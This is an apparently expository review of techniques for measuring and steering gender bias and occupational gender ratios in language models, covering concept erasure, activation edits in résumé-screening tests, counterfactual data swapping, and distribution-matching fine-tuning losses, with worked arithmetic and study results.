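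A classifier can sometimes tell two groups apart even when their averages are equal. Suppose that after erasure the only remaining difference is along one dimension, where two female words are at −2 and 2 and two male words are at −1 and 1. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression gives every word a 50% chance of being female. A nonlinear classifier can square the numbers and sort all four words correctly. Even a simple cutoff at 1.5 would get three of the four right, which is possible because the guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy.

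Language models are nonlinear, so a later layer could in principle recover what LEACE hides from a linear classifier. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Later methods have still blocked some nonlinear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that, after erasure, the nonlinear classifiers it tested could recover almost no gender information from GloVe vectors.

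Gender can also remain readable within one occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a task label, such as occupation, is associated with an attribute, such as gender, no edit can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and among examples that share a label while keeping the label linearly readable.

For example, suppose 90% of the women in a set of biographies are nurses and 10% are surgeons, with the shares reversed for men. If gender is hidden within each occupation, female and male nurses have the same average vector N, and female and male surgeons have the same average S. The average for women is then 0.9N + 0.1S, and the average for men is 0.1N + 0.9S. These are equal only if N = S, in which case a linear classifier can no longer distinguish nurses from surgeons.

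LEACE makes the overall averages equal, so in such data it must either lose information about occupation or leave gender detectable among the nurses. He et al. found that this kind of leakage persisted in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces. They did not test text, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of data. Their variant of LEACE instead equalizes the averages within each label, which is probably more relevant for a system that compares candidates for the same job.

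### Editing language models in hiring tests

In a language model, the hidden representations in each layer, also called activations, correspond to word vectors. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer in turn, because editing one layer changes the input to the next. They used this layer-by-layer method to remove information about parts of speech, not gender.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited models' activations to remove the effects of race and gender on hiring decisions. They gave the models real IT résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

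In a simple version of the test, the instructions worked. Interview rates differed by less than 2 percentage points in the four open models, whose internal activations anyone can edit. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The differences rose to as much as 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, showed the same pattern. The gender differences were generally smaller than the racial ones.

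Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either in the model's written reasoning.

The edit had four steps:

1. Run the model on a separate set of artificial scenarios and compute the average activations in each layer for, say, women and men.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
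3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u.
4. While the model processes a résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint: v → v − (v · u − b)u.

Karvonen and Marks' edit resembles the neutralize step of hard debiasing, but it sets the component to a midpoint instead of zero. Setting it to zero had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that erasing a direction from activations is a special case of LEACE when the activations have an average of zero, equal variance and no correlations. Karvonen and Marks divide by the standard deviations, which tilts the direction, so their edit doesn't fully meet LEACE's condition and the group averages can still differ.

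The edit usually reduced differences in interview rates to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It also reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni network, although Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using explicit signals. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

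The tests covered only two racial groups, two genders and models from 2025 or earlier, and they left out the detailed job descriptions that real screening would normally include. But the direction of the bias does not seem peculiar to this study. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found that language models favoured female and Black candidates, while penalizing disabled ones.

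Internal edits can also backfire. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed the gender direction from five layers of Qwen models that recommended books or films, and the recommendations for different genders became more different. This may be because the edit covered only a few layers and had no midpoint, but nobody has tested that explanation. A developer therefore has to check the model's outputs, even if the edit appears to work on the activations.

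### Why erasure cannot set a ratio such as 41%

Erasure aims to make a model's output independent of gender, which is enough for an interview score that should not depend on gender. It does not set a specific proportion, which a developer needs to do if women should be 41% of the architects in a model's stories.

Suppose that, after erasure, the model's log-odds of choosing *she* over *he* are the same number a for every occupation. If a is −0.85, the model will choose *she* 30% of the time for architects, nurses and every other occupation. This satisfies independence. The 30% comes from the model's general preference for *he*, which erasure isn't designed to change.

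A share of 41% requires log-odds of log(0.41/0.59), or about −0.36. In principle, the developer could reach this by moving the activations to a point t along the gender direction other than the midpoint. If the log-odds equal a + st, where s is the change per unit of t, the right value is t = (−0.36 − a)/s. But a and s are likely to vary with the prompt, so the developer would have to estimate them by measuring the model's output. Matching official statistics would also require a different t for each occupation. Occupation would then predict gender again, so the edit would no longer erase gender information.

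Other edits push a model toward one gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) altered the activations of Llama-2-7B so that words for the chosen gender became more probable than words for the other in 99.2% of cases. A developer could draw "female" at random for 41% of the stories and steer each story accordingly, but the ratio would then come from the random draw, not the edit. The edit also reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the person's profession from the activations, from 56.2% to 49.5%.

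## Changing the training data

A developer can change the proportions in the text a model learns from instead of editing the finished model. It is hard to know which text to change, because chatbots learn in several stages. Developers first pretrain a base model on a huge general corpus, then fine-tune it on example instructions and responses. Many also train it on pairs of better and worse responses, and on tasks with answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

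### Where in training the ratios arise

The base model's ratios seem to come largely from the pretraining text. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a sample of its training corpus. The base model's gender shares by occupation closely followed those in the corpus, although it understated the share of women in every occupation. Later training seems to preserve the pattern. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.98 between the biases of base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Falcon models. The overall share of women can still change even when the correlation is this high.

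Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, measured that change in OLMo 3, a newer model whose developers published the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They asked four versions of the model for short life stories of people in 15 occupations. Each prompt gave the person's occupation and whether they had been to university, but not their gender. Another language model classified the main character's gender in each of the 9,600 stories. This classifier was correct 90.5% of the time on a separate set of stories with a specified gender.

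| Version of OLMo 3 | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After training on instruction examples | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| After training on pairs of responses as well | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| After training on checkable tasks as well | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

The odds here are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man. If women were 40% of the people in an occupation in the base model's output, the odds would be 0.67. Multiplying them by 3.14 gives 2.1, or 68% women. A heavily male occupation would stay heavily male, because the same multiplication would raise a share of 5% to only 14%.

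Compared with 2025 US labour statistics, the models made too many characters women in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and the excess grew with each training stage. The base model already overstated women's share in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered for the study. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women.

They then searched the 2.1 million instruction examples for a cause. Words for women, such as *she* and *mother*, occurred 7.7% more often than words for men, far too small a difference to explain why the odds more than doubled. Most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly in connection with men, which should have pushed the model in the opposite direction.

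The search leaves several possible causes open. It did not cover the pretraining text or the data for the last two stages. The occupation labels also came only from the users' side of each example, whereas fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the responses. Counting the women and men in those responses would be more informative.

The prompts may also have contributed. The base model continued a text that began in the first person, while the later versions received an instruction. The largest jump in the odds, between the base model and the first fine-tuned version, therefore coincides with a change of prompt. The later increases are less certain because their confidence intervals overlap widely. All versions were also told to fill in missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity", which may encourage a model to vary its characters.

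The study covers one model with 7 billion parameters, and Jiang and colleagues found the opposite skew when they directly asked other models for a software developer's gender. Still, anyone who balances the pretraining text should measure the ratios again after every later training stage.

### Swapping gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training sentences in which the gendered words are swapped. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, used a list of pairs such as *he–she*, *king–queen* and *actor–actress*. Take the sentence "Mary is an engineer, and her manager trusts her." Their method works as follows:

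1. Find the words on the list. Here these are both uses of *her* and also *manager*, which the list pairs with *manageress*.
2. Work out what each *her* means. The first is possessive and would become *his*, while the second is an object and would become *him*. A program that labels parts of speech can tell them apart.
3. Check for names. A gendered word stays unchanged if it refers to the same person as a proper noun, since otherwise "Queen Elizabeth" would become "King Elizabeth". Both uses of *her* refer to Mary, so they stay.
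4. Add the copy to the corpus: "Mary is an engineer, and her manageress trusts her."

The copy does not improve the gender balance of engineers in the corpus. If the sentence were about a male engineer called Tom, the corpus would link *he* and *engineer* twice, which could strengthen the stereotype.

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, solved this by swapping names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US Social Security records and matched them by frequency and by how strongly each name indicates gender. Matching by frequency alone could pair *Taylor*, which both women and men use, with *John*, while matching by gender alone could pair the common *James* with the rare *Sybil*. *Sybil* would then appear mostly in contexts typical of men. Another program distinguishes names such as *Rose* and *Mark* from the ordinary words *rose*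 and *mark*. If the match for *Mary* is *John*, the example becomes "John is an engineer, and his manageress trusts him."

They also proposed counterfactual data substitution, which replaces text instead of adding copies. For each document, the program swaps either all the gendered words or none, with equal probability, so that a person keeps the same gender throughout. Unlike augmentation, this doesn't double the corpus or produce the statistical oddity of almost every word occurring an even number of times.

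Neither method removes the pair *manager* and *manageress*. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that this pair implies that a *manager* is a man, although the word now applies to anyone. The list also pairs *governor* with *matron*, and *sire* with *dam*, so a program that applies it literally could change "the governor of Texas" to "the matron of Texas" and "a dam across a river" to "a sire across a river". Words such as *breastfeed* have no counterpart, so "she breastfed her son" becomes "he breastfed his daughter". The pairs also leave out people who are neither women nor men.

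Swapping words from a dictionary produces ungrammatical text and misses unlisted words, and longer lists will not fix all of this. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) therefore trained a model to write the swapped sentences.

### Measured effects of swapping

Lu and colleagues first tested augmentation on a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured the difference in how readily it linked an occupation to *he* and to *she*. Augmentation reduced the average difference by 66%, compared with 32% for hard debiasing of the word vectors and 83% for both together. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. In a second program, however, combining augmentation with debiasing after training reversed the bias from favouring men to favouring women.

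They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and compared the probability of each occupation after "He is a" and "She is a". Simple swapping, without the exception for names, reduced the average difference in log probability by 85%, from 0.054 to 0.008. However, the original difference was small, equivalent to an occupation being only about 6% more probable after one pronoun than after the other. The test also used the same kind of swap as the training, which favours the method. Hard debiasing applied after training reduced the difference almost as much, but it made the model's predictions much worse, raising perplexity from 83 to 1,128 (lower is better).

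Swapping names as well made a clear difference for word embeddings. Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test on embeddings trained on news and on Wikipedia. With substitution and name swapping, the match between the clusters and the words' original gender lean fell by 58% for news and 39% for Wikipedia. But much of the gender information remained in the Wikipedia version, where a classifier could still recover the original lean of 88.9% of the words.

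Swapping preserved legitimate gender differences better than projection did. On analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", the best version of hard debiasing was wrong 27.1% of the time on the news embedding, compared with 9.3% for the unedited vectors. The swapping methods made fewer errors than the unedited vectors.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing a noun's gender can require changing other words in the sentence. If *ingeniero* is replaced with *ingeniera* in "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("The German engineer is very skilled"), the article and both adjectives must also change to keep the sentence grammatical: "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta."

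In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) automated this. Their program analyses a sentence's grammar, changes the gender of a chosen noun, infers which other words must agree with it and produces their new forms. Excluding the chosen nouns, it produced the right form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew.

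They then trained language models on augmented Wikipedia text in four languages. They measured stereotyping as the log ratio of the probabilities a model gives to the masculine and feminine versions of a phrase. This measure fell by a factor of 2.5 on average, with reductions ranging from a factor of 1.2 in Italian to 5 in Spanish. For example, a model trained on the original Spanish text gave "El ingeniero bueno" (the good male engineer) about 41 times the probability of the feminine version, "La ingeniera buena". After augmentation, the masculine phrase was about 7 times as probable.

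Simple swapping made the Spanish model less grammatical. The model trained on swapped text gave the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" about twice the probability of the correct masculine phrase, whereas the model trained on the original text gave the correct phrase almost 100 times the probability of the ungrammatical one.

The four-step method still makes mistakes when a sentence describes one person with two nouns. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may make "ingeniero" feminine and leave "escritor" masculine, because it does not detect that both nouns refer to the same person.

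### Reaching a target other than half

Substituting half of the documents produces an even split, whatever the corpus looked like before. To reach another target, a developer can swap a smaller share of examples in one direction. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 examples about engineers, of which 100 describe women and 900 describe men, and the target is 30% women. If s is the share of the male examples to swap, then

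0.10 + 0.90s = 0.30, so s = 0.20 / 0.90 = 2/9.

Swapping two in nine of the male examples means changing 200 of the 900. The corpus then has 300 female and 700 male engineers.

More generally, raising women's share from f to t requires swapping (t − f) / (1 − f) of the male examples, and lowering it requires swapping (f − t) / f of the female ones. If women were 98% of the dental assistants in a corpus, lowering that to the official US share of 92% would require swapping about 6% of the female examples.

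Adding swapped copies takes more examples than replacing the originals, because each copy also increases the total. For the engineers, the number of copies n must satisfy (100 + n) / (1,000 + n) = 0.30, which gives about 286 copies, compared with 200 replacements.

The calculation is harder for real documents. If a story features a male engineer and a male nurse, swapping gender throughout the document makes both characters women, even if the target requires more women among engineers and fewer among nurses. Someone also has to identify which examples describe a particular engineer and determine that person's gender.

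Training on a corpus in which 30% of engineers are female also does not guarantee that 30% of the engineers in the model's output will be. The original OLMo underrepresented women relative to its training text, so a developer may have to measure the output and adjust the swaps. Lu et al., Hall Maudslay et al. and Zmigrod et al. all aimed for balance, so their results provide little evidence of how precisely partial swapping would reach another ratio.

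### Small curated datasets

Rewriting a pretraining corpus is useful only to someone who can afford to train on it. Fine-tuning on a small set of carefully written examples is much cheaper. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) was an early demonstration, using GPT-3 at OpenAI. Solaiman and Dennison wrote down the positions they wanted the model to take on sensitive topics, then prepared 80 questions with answers of 40 to 340 words that reflected those positions. Only ten of the questions targeted known weaknesses, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", and the other 70 covered broad subjects such as history and technology.

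Human raters judged that the models' answers to new questions fitted the positions significantly better after fine-tuning, especially for the largest model. Fine-tuning on ordinary passages from books and Wikipedia helped much less, so good writing alone does not explain the gain. The largest model's scores stayed within 1% of the original on 12 of 18 capability tests and within 3% on the rest.

The effect on gender was harder to control. Solaiman and Dennison had the models complete prompts such as "She was very" and looked at the most common descriptive words. For women, *Independent* replaced words such as *Mom* and *Breasts*, but so did *Tomboy*. For men, *Gentleman* replaced words such as *Hero* and *King*. PALMS changed how the models described people, but it set no numerical target, and the tests did not measure how often the models described an engineer as a woman.

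*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, with LoRA on a similarly small dataset of 750 sentences, 50 for each of 15 occupations. Every sentence combined a word for assertiveness or competence, such as *confident*, with one for warmth or cooperation. The paper concludes that this kind of training succeeds where preference training fails. But the dataset balances personality traits rather than women and men, and all its sentences follow 18 templates, so the model may mainly learn to produce similar sentences. Preference training can also use datasets built to match a numerical target.

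### Training on text that models wrote

Balancing human-written text is not enough if the corpus also contains model output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested what happens when a model trains repeatedly on model-generated text. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. The model then generated new biographies, which they used as training text for the next round.

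The model either completed human biographies from their first 30 tokens, so that only about half of the resulting text was synthetic, or wrote complete biographies after seeing three human examples. After each round, training continued with the latest model or restarted from an earlier one.

The model had to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. The gender gap is the typical difference in its accuracy between women and men in the same profession, in percentage points.

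| Training text and starting model | Human text only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed biographies, latest model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Completed biographies, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New biographies, latest model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| New biographies, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
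| More rounds on human text | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

The comparison with human text rules out repeated training as the sole cause. The gap stayed between 11 and 13 points on human text but was larger in every round on synthetic text.

Some professions changed far more than the average. In the first row's set-up, the model initially recognized female nurses 9 points more often than male nurses, and by round five the difference was 43 points. The model also had to distinguish attorneys from paralegals, and the gap in favor of male attorneys grew from 21 to 49 points.

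The falling gap in the third row does not mean the model improved. By round five, it scored 24.6% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve on the four-option questions, and a model that guesses has no gender gap because it is equally bad at recognizing everyone.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that gender gaps grow before a model's general abilities decline. The first round supports this for the completed biographies, since the gap rose by 2.6 to 4.3 points while the MMLU score barely changed. The jump to 20.4 came after the score had fallen from 42% to about 34%. The study used one small model and one dataset, so it is weak evidence about larger models trained on varied text. In other research the paper cites, keeping enough human text in the mix prevented or reduced the general decline, but that doesn't show it would prevent the gender gaps.

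The experiment measured how well the model recognized professions, not how many women it wrote about. It gives developers a reason to check synthetic text separately, but it does not show which way that text will move the gender ratios. The direction probably depends on which model wrote the text. Stories from OLMo 3 would add too many women to most of the occupations Gadhia and colleagues tested, while the answers Jiang and colleagues collected would add too many male software developers.

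## Fine-tuning a language model to a chosen distribution

Balancing the training text affects a model's output only indirectly, and later training can shift the ratios again. Fine-tuning can target the ratios in the output directly. A developer who wants half of the lawyers in a model's stories to be women can train the model until its stories come close to that share. The usual methods for refining chatbots are poorly suited to this.

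### Why scoring single responses does not set a ratio

The later stages of a chatbot's training typically use either rewards, which make high-scoring responses more probable, or pairs of better and worse responses. Both methods rely on judging individual responses, but a ratio can only be measured across many. If the target is for half of the lawyers in stories to be women, a single story about a male lawyer is neither right nor wrong.

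Suppose a developer gives one point to every story about a female lawyer and none to the others. The average reward then equals women's share of the lawyers, so it is highest when every lawyer is a woman. Giving all stories the same reward would not change that share.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Training then stops before the share of women reaches 100%, and a reward of the right size would make it stop at 50%. But the right size depends on the original share. A reward that takes lawyers from 18% to 50% women would take nurses from 90% to about 98%, so the developer would need to work out a separate reward for each occupation.

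Rewards can also make the output repetitive. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, trained GPT-2 to write text that a classifier would label very positive. When trained on the reward alone, the model produced strings such as "high quality performance high quality performance product". Adding a KL penalty kept the sentences grammatical, but two sentences accounted for about 80% of 10,000 samples. Both had a perfect score, so no other sentence could earn a higher reward.

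### The closest model that meets the target

Khalifa and colleagues replaced the score with a condition on the model's output as a whole. Let h(x) be 1 if story x is about a female lawyer and 0 if it is about a male one, and let h* be the target share of women. The task is to find the distribution p with the smallest

KL(p ‖ p_base), subject to E_p[h(x)] = h*.

Here p_base is the original model, and E_p[h(x)], the average of h over stories drawn from p, is women's share of the lawyers. The condition alone would allow a model to meet a 50% target by endlessly repeating one story about a woman and one about a man. Minimizing the KL divergence rules this out, because such a model would be very far from the original.

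The solution is an exponential tilt of the original model,

p*(x) = p_base(x) exp(α h(x)) / Z,

where α sets the strength of the tilt and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tilt multiplies the probability of every story about a woman by one factor, exp(α)/Z, and that of every story about a man by another, 1/Z.

No other model that meets the target has a lower KL divergence, because the divergence is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on the shares of women and men, which the target fixes. The second measures how much the stories changed within each gender, and the tilt makes it zero. For example, if a story about a female lawyer who finds a lost puppy was twice as probable as one about a female lawyer who wins a case, it is still twice as probable after the tilt.

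In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter chat model from Google, for short children's stories. Only 18% of the stories that began "Once upon a time there was a lawyer" had a female lawyer, whereas 41% of US attorneys were women in 2024. Some stories left the lawyer's gender unclear, but counting the other 82% as male simplifies the calculation.

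Raising women's share to 50% means multiplying the weight of each story about a woman by 0.50/0.18, or 2.78, and that of each story about a man by 0.50/0.82, or 0.61. The cost in KL divergence is

0.5 log(0.5/0.18) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.82) ≈ 0.51 − 0.25 = 0.26 nats.

| | Original model | Even split | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women among the lawyers | 18% | 50% | 41% |
| Multiplier for stories about women | 1 | 2.78 | 2.28 |
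| Multiplier for stories about men | 1 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Strength of the tilt, α | 0 | 1.52 | 1.15 |
| KL divergence from the original (nats) | 0 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Matching the US share requires about half as much change to the model's distribution as an even split does, because the US share is closer to the original ratio. Both changes are small because they are spread over a whole story. Over 200 tokens, the longest story Smith and colleagues allowed, 0.26 nats is about a thousandth of a nat per token. In principle, fine-tuning can therefore change a model's gender ratio a great deal while leaving its writing otherwise almost the same.

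### Training a model to match the tilt

The formula shows how to reweight stories, but it does not produce a model that writes them in the new proportions. Khalifa and colleagues' method for getting such a model works as follows:

1. Draw many texts from the original model and find the α at which the reweighted texts meet the target.
2. Let a model write new texts, starting with the original one. Give each text a weight equal to its tilted probability divided by the probability that the writing model gave it.
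3. Train a copy of the model to make each text more probable in proportion to its weight.
4. When the copy is closer to the tilted distribution than the writing model is, let the copy write the texts from then on.

The last step matters when the desired texts are rare. A model that seldom writes about women produces few useful examples at first, but more as training progresses.

Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. Training toward a target of 50% raised the share to 36.7% according to their results table, or 35.6% according to their text, closing about two thirds of the gap.

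Another experiment had targets for four fields at once. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% of biographies and business from 10.9% to 10.2%, both close to their 10% targets. Science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 31.6%, but the target for each was 40%. Combining a fixed subject with a gender ratio was harder still. When the target was biographies of scientists only, half of them women, 74.7% of the biographies were about scientists and 28.8% were about women.

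According to Khalifa and colleagues, training a model to match the tilted distribution is harder than finding that distribution. Their exact figures come from GPT-2, a 2019 model, so they are a poor guide to current models, but later researchers have also worked on the training step.

### The relax loss and the reward loss

Smith and colleagues proposed two losses for this step. The relax loss turns the target from a strict condition into a penalty:

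L_relax = (E_p[h(x)] − h*)² + λ KL(p ‖ p_base),

where p is now the model in training. The first term is the squared gap between women's share and the target. While women are below the target, training makes stories about women more probable, and this push weakens as the gap closes. If the share overshoots, the push reverses. A fixed reward for stories about women has no such correction.

λ sets how much weight the relax loss gives to staying close to the original model. In the simplified lawyer example, the loss is lowest at about 44% women if λ is 0.1 and at about 49% if λ is 0.01. A smaller λ brings the share closer to the target but allows larger changes to the rest of the model's writing.

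Each training step estimates women's share from a limited number of stories. With 64 stories, the estimate would typically be off by about 6 percentage points even for a perfectly balanced model. This sampling error makes the squared gap too large on average, so Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of the error's contribution.

The reward loss keeps the form of ordinary reward training but derives the reward from the target. Leaving out a constant, it is

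L_reward = KL(p ‖ p_base) − α E_p[h(x)].

The program estimates α from the original model's stories, as Khalifa and colleagues did. Each occupation needs a separately calculated reward. For an even split among lawyers, each story about a woman receives a reward of 1.52 points. The KL penalty counteracts this reward more strongly as women's share rises, and the two balance at exactly 50%.

The reward loss has the same target as Khalifa and colleagues' method, the tilted distribution p*, but it minimizes KL(p ‖ p*) instead of KL(p* ‖ p). This lets training use the model's own stories without reweighting them.

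Estimating α requires examples of both genders. If the original model's sample contains no female mechanics, no finite α will reach the target. The relax loss avoids this calculation, but it too can only reinforce stories that the model writes. In simulations with 100 samples per step, Smith and colleagues tried to halve the probability of a rare outcome. Both losses removed 80% to 90% of the error when the outcome started at about 1%, but only about half when it started at 0.1%. Occupations in which a model almost never mentions one gender are therefore likely to be the hardest to adjust.

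### Results for Gemma's stories

Smith and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma toward an even gender split in eight occupations at once, using a single LoRA adapter. At each step, the model wrote 64 stories per occupation. The prompt already asked for male and female characters with "roughly EQUAL PROBABILITIES". This instruction had reduced the imbalance but left much of it for training to correct.

Imbalance here is the difference between the numbers of men and women divided by their total, so it is 0.64 when 18% are women. Khalifa and colleagues' method reduced the average imbalance by about 81%. The relax loss reduced it by up to 94%, leaving less than a third as much. If those averages applied to the lawyers, the share of women would rise from 18% to about 44% with the first method and 48% with the relax loss. The reward loss did only slightly better than Khalifa and colleagues' method.

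The relax loss produced the threefold gain but moved the model further from the original. The distance was still small. Smith and colleagues added the KL divergences in both directions and got less than 1.7 nats per story, or less than 0.01 nats per token. They recommend trying the reward loss first because it doesn't require a search for a good λ.

The improvement did not carry over reliably to other occupations. Of six that Smith and colleagues left out of the training, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. Six occupations are too few to estimate how often the improvement would fail to carry over, but they show that a developer cannot assume it will. A chatbot gets requests about thousands of occupations, so this problem matters more than gaining the last few percentage points on the eight in the training set.

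The prompt also made the task easier by supplying the opening sentence up to the word *named*. The first word the model wrote was usually the character's name, which settled the gender in most stories. When a request leaves the opening to the model, the model can introduce a character in many more ways.

Another weakness is the program that determined each character's gender. It checked whether the second sentence began with a pronoun such as *she*, and otherwise looked for a title or a gendered first name in the opening sentence. It scored male characters −1, female characters 1, and stories with no such clue 0. A model could therefore reach the target average of zero by writing more ambiguous stories, and the imbalance score would not detect this because it excludes them.

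Image generators can be fine-tuned in a similar way. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion on batches of its own pictures. A classifier estimated the gender of each face, and the program then chose which faces to change so that the batch would match the target with the least overall change. On occupations outside the training set, the average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.67 to 0.23, or to 0.16 when they balanced race at the same time. Balancing gender and race also unintentionally reduced the share of older people from 20.2% to 14.7%. When they added a target of 25% for older people, the share was 24.8%. Training the part of the model that draws the image sometimes spoiled skin texture. It also led the model to produce faces that the classifier assigned to one gender but people would assign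 to the other. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend training the part that interprets the text.

### Training on the probabilities of template sentences

Shrestha and Srinivasan trained directly on their template scores, without sampling. The basic version of their loss is the bias score itself, which is the average KL divergence from the target shares. This method doesn't need a classifier to infer gender, but the training doesn't use any text the model writes freely.

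For real-world targets, they were concerned that the occupations furthest from their targets would dominate the training. They therefore trained on the mostly male, mostly female and balanced occupations in separate batches. For each group, the loss became

w · L / (μ + ε),

where L is the group's current divergence, μ is a running average of its recent divergence, ε is a tiny constant and w is a weight. Suppose one group has a divergence of 0.20 and another has 0.02. The plain loss would count the first ten times as heavily. Dividing each by its own running average brings both close to 1.

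The weight w was supposed to slow training for groups whose divergence varied a lot. In the published formula, however, w is at least 0.8 for groups far from their targets and at least 1.0 for the others, and it rises above these minimums only if the running average exceeds about 0.8. No model started with an average above 0.27 in any group. The weight was therefore probably constant in practice, and most of the adjustment to training came from dividing by μ.

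The more elaborate loss brought little benefit. It reduced the overall divergence from official US shares by 66% in DistilBERT, 67% in BERT-base and 60% in BERT-large. The plain loss reduced it by 64%, 65% and 61%, and did less damage to the models' ability to predict words.

### Near-equality in BERT, partial success in Llama

Shrestha and Srinivasan tested the trained models on occupations and templates held out of training. With equal shares as the target, the plain loss reduced the divergence by more than 98% in all three BERT-type models and in every group of occupations. In BERT-base, this corresponds roughly to a typical split moving from 78/22 to 52/48.

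Real-world shares are harder to match for unfamiliar occupations. An equality target is the same for every occupation, but to match official shares, the model has to estimate a different figure for each new occupation from what it already associates with the job. In BERT-base, the divergence for mostly female occupations stayed at 0.040 after fine-tuning with the adaptive loss.

Shrestha and Srinivasan fine-tuned the two Llama models only toward official US shares because both already appeared balanced on the templates. The scores are half the usual KL divergence.

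| Group of occupations | Llama 3.2 3B, before | Llama 3.2 3B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 0.199 | 0.089 | 0.181 | 0.069 |
| Mostly female | 0.108 | 0.051 | 0.114 | 0.057 |
| Balanced | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The divergence fell by 50–62% in the mostly male and mostly female groups, but a large gap remains. For an occupation that is 10% female, a score of 0.181 corresponds to a predicted female share of about 50%, and a score of 0.069 to about 32%.

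Results for the balanced occupations got worse, by 255% in the smaller model and 187% in the larger one. These percentages are large because the starting values were so low. For an occupation with an even split, the model went from about 3 percentage points off the target to about 6. A plausible cause is that training the model to separate male jobs from female ones also separated jobs that should have stayed in the middle.

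The Llama scores have a more serious problem. They probably average the loss over the tokens in each sentence, which makes the model look more balanced than it is. If so, the training used the same distorted measure. For a ten-token sentence, a measured split of 68 to 32 would mean that the model gives the male version about 1,900 times the probability of the female one. A model that still scores as too balanced on the templates might then write almost no women in these occupations. The BERT scores avoid this problem because they use only the probability of the gendered word. Shrestha and Srinivasan left freely written text to future work, so they could not have noticed this effect.

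Training also made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. When the target was equal shares, the word-prediction loss of the BERT-type models rose by 2% to 15%. AttenD is an earlier method that equalizes how much attention a model gives to words such as *he* and *she*. It did about as well on gender but raised BERT-base's loss from less than 0.5 to 10.8, so a gender score near zero does not rule out serious damage to a model's word prediction.

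When the target was real-world shares, the adaptive loss raised the word-prediction loss by 12% to 56%, with the largest increase in BERT-large. Shrestha and Srinivasan then added a term that rewarded the model for still predicting the words in the training templates. This cut the increase to between 5% and 28% and preserved most of the improvement in gender shares. The Llama models degraded less, with perplexity on two collections of text rising by 1% to 6%.

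### Choosing the gender before writing the response

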